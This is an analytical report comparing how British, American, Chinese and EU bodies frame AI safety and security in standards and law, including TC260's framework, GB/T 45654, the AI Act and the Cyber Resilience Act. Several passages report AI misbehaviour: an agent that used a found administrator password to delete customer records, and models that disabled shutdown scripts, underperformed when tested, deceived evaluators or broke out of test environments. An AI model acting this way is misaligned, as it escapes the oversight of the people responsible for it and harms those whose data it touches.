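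This is safety guidance by the definitions used here, although two of the three agencies behind it are security agencies. It doesn't cover attacks. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, points out that the practices treat actions caused by a planted instruction or a backdoored model as instructed. Such actions therefore fall outside the definition of an incident. The American agencies adapted security procedures for cases with no attacker, whereas British officials had excluded safety from a security code.

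This is the best support for the vehicle thesis in either institute's record. The practices draw on NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents and carry out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Work on the subject also preceded the incidents that AI companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, included the Action Plan's request to add AI to existing incident procedures. The later incidents may have made the work more urgent or changed its focus.

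However, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and only "may also apply" to companies that deploy them. The company whose agent deleted its customers' records would be in the second group. The Mitiga executive adds that the practices do nothing for outside organisations that a runaway agent breaks into. He also criticises them for recommending that developers monitor the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. His company has a commercial interest in this kind of work, but the example of the stolen password supports his criticism, since a login record would have been the clearest sign of trouble.

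### Bias work at NIST

Work on bias has survived at NIST in a collaboration with the US intelligence services. In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six task groups, one of which has "bias effects" in its title. That group will work with the intelligence services' research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerabilities. NIST said the work would support the use of language models in intelligence analysis.

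Here too, a safety subject remained on the agenda once a security agency had a use for it. The group's stated purpose is to serve intelligence analysts, who need models that don't distort evidence. Some methods for detecting distortion might also help an employer check a hiring tool, but somebody else would have to adapt the results for job applicants.

The consortium also gained Task Group 8, which deals with agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. NIST had announced only six groups in May, and Task Group 8 had commented on the incident practices by October, so NIST seems to have added it over the summer.

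### From research to standards

The British institute's record is a poor guide to what standards will require. While DSIT was drafting the code of practice, the institute was part of the same department, had some of the world's leading experts on testing models, and was already testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour. DSIT nevertheless cut the draft's requirement to test that models perform as intended, along with its recommendation on red teaming.

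Standards work has not always followed the institutes' shift towards security. SC 42 published its specification on unwanted bias in 2024, and the British institute's withdrawal from the subject did not affect it. The American renaming had not turned NIST's international standards work towards security by March 2026, when only one of the 15 ISO/IEC projects on its list was mainly about security. Most of those commitments probably predate the renaming, so the list may change.

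Research also leaves open what a standard should require. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI systems can be, but a standard would have to specify how persuasive a system may be, in which settings, and how an assessor should check. National bodies would then have to agree on those rules, which involves disputes about advertising and political speech that an experiment can't resolve. Similarly, a test for loss of control can show that a model is able to copy itself without establishing what level of ability should stop its release.

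NIST has a direct route from research to standards. One of the consortium's task groups writes "zero drafts", early texts on testing and evaluating AI that NIST plans to submit to private standards bodies. If a draft included instructions for developers to test for unauthorised actions, an international standard could address misaligned agents, which interest CAISI. Outsiders would have trouble following the draft's progress. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since setting it up.

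## China's standards, where one word means both safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the English name changed, but in Chinese both names would normally contain *anquan*. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may cover hackers, political content, social stability and loss of human control together, and its translator has to choose an English word for the title.

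Translators don't choose consistently between "safety" and "security". National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is China's most influential AI standards body, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). TC260 used "safety" in the English title of its general guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), but China Daily (2024) described the same document as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". TC260 used "security" in the English title of its national standard on generative AI, issued in April 2025. Georgetown's CSET changed this to "safety" in its translation because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. For a companion standard on training data, CSET used "safety" for the draft and "security" for the final version.

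This makes it unreliable to count Chinese safety and security standards by title. The generative AI standard would count as a security standard under its official English title and a safety standard under CSET's, so it has to be classified by its contents.

### What the governance framework covers

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网, the state news agency's website. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work. The framework is guidance and imposes no duties by itself. It is meant to reach companies through national standards and then industry rules, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary.

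TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computing equipment. Application risks come from how people use AI, and derivative risks come from its effects on society. The table sorts the inherent risks and the risks of agents and robots by their main cause.

| Source of risk | Attack on the AI system | With or without an attacker | No attacker needed |
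|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Injection attacks and tampering | Unreliable safety mechanisms | Invented answers; behaviour outside expectations |
| Algorithms | | Poor robustness | Unexplained decisions; bias |
| Data | Poisoning | Mishandling and leaks; flawed synthetic data | Unsuitable content; unclear sources; poor labelling; false statements about people |
| Computing | | Flawed chips and platforms; flawed software components | |
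| Agents | Hijacked or poisoned tools | Misused permissions; faulty planning; corrupted memory | |
| Robots | | Distorted perception; failures that spread through a group | Physical accidents; harm from close contact with people |

TC260 lists 17 inherent risks. Only two arise purely from attacks, while eight need no attacker and six can arise either way. The remaining risk is the loss of chips, software and services when another country imposes export controls, which is deliberate but not an attack on an AI system. So although TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, its list contains more safety risks than security risks. The entry on bias covers the hiring tool that could meet every requirement in the European standard, EN 304 223.

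The application risks also include criminals using AI to hack and defences failing to keep up with them. OhmyNews also lists several political and cultural risks, including illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity.

### From predicted to reported loss of control

TC260 has included loss of control in all three versions. Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian article that relays Reuters, describes the first two. In 2024 TC260 could not rule out that AI would one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added a warning about a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle on preventing loss of control. The second version was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of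 humanity, according to a commentary on the regulator's website reported by China Daily (2025).

The 2026 version relies less on prediction. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators and refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores, which resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

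The agent that logged in with an administrator's password and deleted customer records fits this description closely. TC260's wording covers permissions an agent takes for itself, which EN 304 223 may not cover. According to OhmyNews, TC260's appendix on agents also calls for human approval of high-risk operations, which would probably have prevented the deletion. The European standard only recommends making oversight possible.

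Chinese officials have begun to turn this guidance into rules. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. Their policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group, said it would be the world's first.

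Practice is some way behind the standards. Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the regulator's technical centres, told state media that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

### The standard for generative AI services

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets more precise rules. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. The vendor page *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as recommended, but officials can use it when they register services capable of shaping public opinion, so providers of those services have a practical reason to comply. CSET doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies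 compete so hard.

An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content.

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets |
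| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

None of the 31 risks is an attack on an AI system. A few separate clauses cover attackers, and under them providers must audit their code for vulnerabilities, inspect models for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection and data theft, and keep the training environment apart from the one that serves users. The standard's main purpose is therefore safety, despite "Cybersecurity" in its title, though it counts criticism of the state as a harm.

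The content rules bar a provider from using a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and require at least 90% of a model's sampled output, before any later filtering, to be free of all 31 risks. The reference method for assessments calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk under socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also calls for at least 500 questions that a model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't comply by refusing every political question.

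None of the standard's requirements or 31 listed risks concerns an AI system escaping human control. Providers need emergency procedures and monitoring staff, but the staff are there to improve the quality and safety of content. TC260 had included loss of control in its framework seven months before the standard came out, so the omission is more likely due to the standard's scope than to ignorance of the danger. The standard covers services that generate content for the public, not agents that act for a company. For the same reason, it would probably not cover the biased hiring tool, even though its list includes gender and age discrimination.

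### Measuring what "safety" means in three places

Guo and Zhang tried to measure such differences across official texts from the EU, the United States and China. Their corpus covers 2023 to 2025, and the examples they name are the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases) through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair:

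$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of windows that contain term $x$, and $P(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. A score of 1 means the two terms always appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict.

Guo and Zhang also used the scores to decide which terms to link in a network, then calculated three measures of each term's centrality. Degree centrality is the share of other terms a term is linked to. Betweenness centrality is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms.

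| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.37) | Risk (0.39) | *Anquan* (0.29) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.45) | Education (0.44) | Generated or synthetic content (0.48) |
| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

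The Chinese results are consistent with GB/T 45654, which tests generated content against a list that includes social stability. The evidence for the American result is much weaker. A 15-token window that moves one token at a time passes over an isolated word 15 times. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 American windows, so each word seems to occur only once in the American corpus. A single passage may have produced the finding that Americans think of safety as robustness. "Health" occurs 83 times in the European texts.

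A few documents probably dominate the American corpus. "Automated system", the preferred term in the White House's October 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, occurs 209 times, more often than "AI". Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the administration that later renamed the American institute. The Chinese texts also predate the 2026 framework, which addresses agents.

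Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that joins technical and political subjects, but their figures only partly support this. *Anquan* has the most links in the Chinese network, 14 out of a possible 49, but "safety" has just as many in both the American and European networks. The betweenness of *anquan* is about the same as that of "safety" in the American network and lower than that of "safety" in the European one. Some of its prominence may come from the fact that it means both "safety" and "security". It occurs 196 times in the Chinese texts, while the two English words together occur 247 times in a somewhat larger European corpus.

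They conclude that the three governments regulate fundamentally different things under one name, and that technical adjustment can't reconcile the differences. That seems too strong. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. TC260's warning about models that take permissions without authorisation is also close to what CAISI asked about in its 2026 request for information, which included uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives.

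### What a broad definition lets in

TC260's framework is good evidence for part of the vehicle thesis. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, yet its framework covers bias, invented answers and models that deceive their evaluators, and it didn't first have to argue that these subjects belonged to security. British officials had to decide whether their code covered safety, and they left it out. If the mandatory agent standard includes the framework's recommendations, China will have used a security committee to give loss-of-control rules more force than they have in EN 304 223.

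The breadth of *anquan* also allows the term to include censorship. In introducing *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation of the draft standard on training data, CSET notes that the draft's definition of safety and security includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A government that wants such censorship can present it as safety or as security, and *anquan* covers both.

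Combining these aims can also weaken the protections that other countries would recognise as safety. GB/T 45654 sets one pass rate for all 31 risks. In a test of 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 450 on discrimination, a model could give discriminatory answers to 180 of the 450 (40%) and still score 91% if it made no other mistakes. A provider worried about political trouble would have good reason to focus on the other questions.

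This is a form of crowding out, but by content control rather than protection against hackers, which takes up only a few clauses. Still, Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in 2025 about losing control of AI, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

Treating AI failures as security matters also affects who hears about them. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that Chinese rules from 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public (American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either). The developer Z.ai kept a public list of vulnerabilities its model had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems, but none reports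 an agent that broke into another organisation. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because Chinese developers contain their agents better or because they disclose less.

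## The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

China's cybersecurity committee put hacking, bias and loss of control into one framework, while the EU mostly divides them between two 2024 laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not anyone attacks them. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software that connects to a device or a network. Both laws give legal effect to harmonised standards, so comparing them is a good way to check whether security or safety standards end up with more legal force.

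### How the two laws fit together

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults that occur without an attack, so Article 15 covers safety as well as security.

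A high-risk system that connects to a network usually falls under both laws. Article 12 of the CRA spares its manufacturer from proving its cybersecurity twice. The product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement on three conditions:

- The product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of the CRA's Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes, mainly for handling vulnerabilities, meet Part II.
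- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product complies, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) stresses the first two conditions and argues that the CRA gives technical meaning to a term the AI Act left open. The third condition may be harder to meet. It looks circular, because a manufacturer must show that it provides the level of protection Article 15 requires before the law treats it as complying with Article 15. The condition is probably meant to stop manufacturers from relying on ordinary measures, such as encrypted connections, that don't protect against poisoned training data.

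The CRA's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, support this reading. They say the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover data poisoning and other attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how an AI system behaves. The AI Act has similar wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 77*, and both passages are about attacks. Article 12 of the CRA also leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements untouched, so a manufacturer can't use a security assessment to avoid the safety half of the AI Act's Article 15.

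In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The stated aim was to make the link more visible without changing it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) lists the new provision as applying from 2 August 2026, although Article 15 doesn't apply to any system until December 2027.

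### Who checks the product

The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the CRA's requirements too. If the procedure requires a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state), that body can check both sets of requirements, provided the authorities have confirmed that it meets the CRA's criteria for assessors.

The exception covers products that the CRA classes as "important" or "critical" because a flaw in them could endanger many other systems. Suppose a manufacturer builds AI into a network switch, and the AI serves as a safety component of an electricity grid. The AI Act lets the manufacturer assess such a system itself, a procedure called internal control. Under the CRA, however, a notified body must examine the switch's cybersecurity unless the manufacturer has fully applied a harmonised standard or a recognised equivalent. Article 12 applies the CRA's stricter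 procedure to cybersecurity and internal control to everything else.

An outside assessor might therefore check whether hackers can get into the switch, while only the manufacturer checks whether its AI makes dangerous mistakes when no one is attacking it. This is the clearest case in the two laws of security getting stronger enforcement than safety. The legislators only wanted to prevent a product from escaping the CRA's outside assessment just because it also contained high-risk AI.

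Safety standards matter more for a connected toy with an AI safety component. Toy law can let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards. For these toys, the Omnibus allows this only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission writes itself) covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A finished cybersecurity standard would not be enough without the standards on risk management, data and human oversight.

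### A hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a software company sells the biased hiring tool described earlier as a program that employers install and connect to the internet. The tool is a "product with digital elements" under the CRA, and recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If the company only sold access through a website, the CRA might not apply. The table shows the main duties. Numbers beginning "prEN" are draft European Standards from CEN and CENELEC's JTC 21.

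| Duty | Law | Who checks before sale | Relevant standard | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | CRA, Article 14 | Nobody; authorities receive the reports | None needed | 11 September 2026 |
| Risk management, data, logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness | AI Act, Articles 9–15 | The vendor | Drafts including prEN 18228 and prEN 18229-1 | 2 December 2027 |
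| Quality management | AI Act, Article 17 | The vendor | Draft prEN 18286 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cybersecurity of the AI system | AI Act, Article 15, or the CRA route | The vendor | Draft prEN 18282 | 2 December 2027 |
| Secure design and vulnerability handling | CRA, Article 13 | The vendor | CRA standards in preparation | 11 December 2027 |

The vendor does its own assessment in every row where one is required. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. No outsider has to check the hiring tool for bias or security before it goes on sale.

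The tool must meet the AI Act's Article 15 from 2 December 2027, but the CRA's Article 12 applies only from 11 December, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. A vendor launching the tool in that nine-day gap might have to prove its cybersecurity under the AI Act alone, unless authorities accept an early CRA declaration.

For a vendor that launches before 2 December, the exemption for existing systems could matter more than the delay. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that the exemption also covers further copies of the same model. An employer could buy an unchanged version of the biased tool in 2029, and the vendor would never have had to meet the AI Act's data requirements. Many vendors will lose the exemption because software changes often, and systems intended for public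 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

### Harms that only one law reaches

The recitals to the European Union's Omnibus list the AI-specific risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. Of these, only attacks necessarily involve an adversary. The CRA addresses cybersecurity risks "in a targeted manner" and leaves other safety risks to other product laws.

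Whether the CRA covers bias in the hiring tool depends on how the bias arose. If an attacker corrupted the training data so that the tool ranked women lower, the vendor's CRA risk assessment should have considered that attack and, where relevant, its effect on fundamental rights. If the tool learned the same bias from an employer's past decisions, only the AI Act would require the vendor to look for it. The article *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* points out that attacks on connected products can harm people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The CRA protects those interests mainly against harm caused by security failures.

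The Omnibus made bias easier to investigate, although it postponed the duty to do so. Vendors of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends that permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. An employer could now use such data to test a hiring tool itself, under strict safeguards, but the extension doesn't require it to.

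The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover the agent that found an administrator's password and deleted customer records, because tidying a customer database isn't a listed use. If the agent is a commercial product, its manufacturer may still have to report the deletion under the CRA, which requires manufacturers to report severe incidents. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of important data or functions. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

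The first warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects "unlawful or malicious acts", so the duty to report seems to cover some misbehaviour that involves no attacker. The manufacturer could argue that its agent's own security never failed and that the customer had left a password in an old file. None of the published guidance cited here settles the point, so a cautious manufacturer would report the incident.

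### Which duties arrive first

The Omnibus changed the order in which the two laws take effect.

| Date | Duties | Subject | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models | Both | Same |
| 11 September 2026 | CRA reporting | Security | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Safety | New rule |
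| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Both | 2 August 2026 |
| 11 December 2027 | Main CRA duties | Security | Same |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products | Both | 2 August 2027 |

Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* confirms both CRA dates. Under the original timetable, the AI Act's duties for listed uses would have started 16 months before the main CRA duties, and those for AI in regulated products four months before. Now the duties for listed uses start nine days before the main CRA duties, and those for AI in regulated products start almost eight months after.

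Security duties therefore take effect before safety duties for a connected toy, and for incident reporting generally. The lead is longer for wireless products because they already have EU cybersecurity rules under an older regulation. According to *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339* (2026) by CAICT, a Chinese research institute that follows foreign regulation, the CRA replaces those rules on 11 December 2027. For the hiring tool, security and safety duties take effect at almost the same time.

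The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of factory robots will therefore have duties under the CRA before the new AI safety requirements apply, although machinery law already covers ordinary physical dangers.

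The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards, but A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text sets fixed deadlines instead. This prevents the safety duties from being postponed automatically each time a standards committee falls behind, but a vendor could have to comply before it has a harmonised standard to follow.

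### Whether security work caused the delay

In the Omnibus, the European Union says the delay is mainly because standards and other guidance were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the AI Act needs. It doesn't mention competition from cybersecurity work, but legislators might not admit to that, so the progress of the drafts is a better test.

JTC 21 writes both security and safety standards for the AI Act, so it offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison between the two. If JTC 21 had prioritized security, the security draft should have come out first.

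- Quality management came first. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) shows that the draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, with publication forecast for 31 January 2027.
- The cybersecurity draft followed more than six months later. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives an enquiry period of 15 May to 14 July 2026.
- The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the one on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also went to enquiry in May 2026.

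The security draft was as late as the safety drafts. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026) dates the start of the project to 2 October 2024, so it took 19 months to reach public enquiry. ETSI turned the British draft code into an adopted European Standard in slightly less time, which again suggests that how long a standard takes depends more on the organisation than on the subject.

The AI Act's original timetable was also tight, giving companies and standards bodies 24 months between entry into force and the main high-risk duties, compared with 36 under the CRA. Three important draft standards reached public enquiry less than three months before the original deadline. The extension lengthened the AI Act's period for listed uses to 40 months, slightly longer than the CRA's.

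To speed up the AI work, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry went well, and that JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. It gave AI Act standards unusual priority, which counts against the crowding-out thesis, though the first versions may have faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

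The slow start of JTC 21's work and the short original deadline explain the delay better than competition for people does. Work on the AI Act and CRA standards may still have competed for the same people, since ETSI's experts were drafting CRA standards in 2025 and national standards bodies had to review drafts for both laws within months of each other in 2026. But the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before most of that reviewing began.

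### Why the Official Journal matters

ETSI's CRA standards cover particular kinds of product. ETSI (2025) planned work on 18 categories. CAICT's *ETSI publishes draft cybersecurity standards* (2026) reports that early drafts on products including browsers, password managers and virtual private networks appeared in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* dates 17 final drafts to 13 August and says vendors "will have to meet" them.

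ETSI's drafts do not yet have the force of harmonised standards. ETSI sent them to 41 member organisations for public enquiry and says they "aim to become" harmonised standards. Under Article 27 of the CRA, ETSI must first adopt the text, and the Commission must then assess it and publish a reference to it in the Official Journal. Even then the standard stays voluntary, though a manufacturer that follows it gains the presumption of conformity and, for a product such as a network switch, may be able to avoid an outside assessor.

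EN 304 223 looks much like these drafts. Its number comes from the same series as EN 304 617 on browsers, and it has already passed its vote. But it grew out of a British code, not a Commission request for a standard to support either law, and the Estonian catalogue entry lists no related EU legislation. Unless the standard is cited in the Official Journal, a vendor that met every provision would still have to show that it had satisfied the AI Act or the CRA. It could include its compliance in its technical file as evidence, but an authority would not have to presume it was enough.

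The Commission could change this by requesting, assessing and citing a suitable version, but that seems unlikely while JTC 21 is writing prEN 18282 for the same purpose. The title of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) describes it as cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, and DIN notes that it covers security specific to AI, not conventional cybersecurity. A vendor might therefore use a CRA standard for passwords and updates, and prEN 18282 for poisoning and similar attacks. The AI standard would be especially useful for meeting Article 12's third condition. Neither standard would give a presumption of conformity on bias, which depends on JTC 21's other work.

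If the standards bodies miss their deadlines, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. This gives safety requirements a second route to legal force, but the Commission would need the same expertise that JTC 21 has struggled to turn into finished standards.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act combines safety and security duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties support each other, since someone who steals a model can try to remove its guardrails.

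The Commission's July 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, covers safety and security in a single chapter. Companies that follow it assess risks including loss of control and harmful manipulation, which can occur without anyone breaking into the model. This is good evidence for a version of the vehicle thesis in which safety and security share a legal instrument from the start, so safety requirements don't have to be presented as something else.

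The code has less force than a harmonised standard. Companies can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the European Union states in the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The duties apply to the few companies that provide these models, not to a vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model.

The Omnibus expands the role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The office will generally also supervise AI systems that a model's provider, or another company in the same group, builds on that model. It could then examine both a model and its developer's own agent, while national authorities would usually supervise an agent that an unrelated company built on the same model.

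## Industry groups that write AI security guidance

Unlike a harmonised standard, which gets its legal effect from a citation in the EU's Official Journal, industry guidance can become a de facto standard without any official act. This usually happens because a group publishes early and companies use what is available. OWASP's list of the ten most serious web security flaws, first published in 2003, spread this way. Makers of testing tools sorted their findings by its categories, and customers asked suppliers to test against it. The payment card industry's security standard, which shops must follow under their contracts, then cited OWASP's guidance as an example of good practice.

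OWASP has tried to repeat this with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reports that OWASP published an open letter around the time of the Bletchley summit, asking governments to adopt practical AI security standards from open organisations like OWASP. In January 2025 the British government published a guide to its AI security code. One of OWASP's project leaders wrote the guide.

### The main groups

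| Group | Who takes part | Money | Who decides | Main AI output | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Volunteers | Sponsors, including security companies | Project leaders | AI Exchange; Top 10 for LLM Applications | Exchange changes constantly; Top 10 editions in 2023 and 2024 |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE staff and outside contributors | Mainly US government contracts | MITRE | Catalogue of attacks and defences | Often several updates a year |
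| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Technology and security companies | Sponsors | Governing board and technical committee | Papers, including principles for agents | Agent principles about a year after launch |
| Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) | Companies and individual experts | Membership, training and certification | Working groups, after public comment | AI Controls Matrix | First version in July 2025 |

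OWASP's two main AI products are the Top 10, a short list of risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs), and the AI Exchange, a free 383-page online guide. The AI Exchange credits 83 people from 25 countries. Anyone can propose a change to it, but people must apply to become authors, and a leadership team of three runs the project.

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Its ATLAS catalogue grew out of a 2020 project with Microsoft and other companies, and sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and method. Security teams can use it to plan tests and to describe incidents in the same terms.

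The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a consortium that develops technical standards. CoSAI lists 14 founding sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone may contribute to its projects, but according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, sponsoring companies are represented on the governing board and the technical steering committee.

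CSA's AI Controls Matrix is perhaps the industry guidance that buyers can use most directly in contracting. It contains 243 control objectives and comes with a questionnaire that a buyer can ask a supplier to fill in before signing.

### How OWASP came to be cited in EN 304 223

ETSI's European Standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists related publications at the start of most of its 13 principles. OWASP's AI Exchange appears under 10 of them, the first nine and the twelfth. Principle 11 cites only the British data protection regulator, and principles 10 and 13 cite nothing, so OWASP appears in every list that includes an industry source.

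| Source | Principles citing it | Document |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 10 | AI Exchange |
| NCSC | 7 | Guidelines for secure AI development |
| World Economic Forum and IBM | 7 | Presidio AI Framework |
| MITRE | 5 | ATLAS mitigations |
| Cisco | 5 | Responsible AI Framework |
| Nvidia | 4 | NeMo Guardrails |
| Google | 3 | Secure AI Framework |
| Amazon | 2 | Cloud Adoption Framework for AI |
| OpenAI | 1 | Preparedness Framework |

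The lists go back to a review that DSIT commissioned from Mindgard, an AI security company. For the review, *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, Garraghan (2024) searched for advice from academics, companies and governments. He was Mindgard's chief executive and a professor at Lancaster University. The UK government said the review informed its draft code, but the government also said it had matched publications to principles to indicate "where there are crossovers". A crossover shows that two documents cover the same subject, but doesn't show that one drew on the other.

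Later edits suggest that the citation lists had little connection to the wording. After the consultation, DSIT retitled principle 4 and replaced its main requirement but left its four citations unchanged. ETSI then removed the code's citations of Microsoft, under six principles, and Deloitte, under four, but hardly changed the provisions. The British draft cited OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT as a source on secure design. ETSI cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead, probably to correct a mistake.

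Citation counts also don't reliably show which source a code was based on. DSIT based its code on the NCSC guidelines, but they are cited under three fewer principles than the AI Exchange is. ETSI calls all these references informative, so a company doesn't have to follow any of them to conform.

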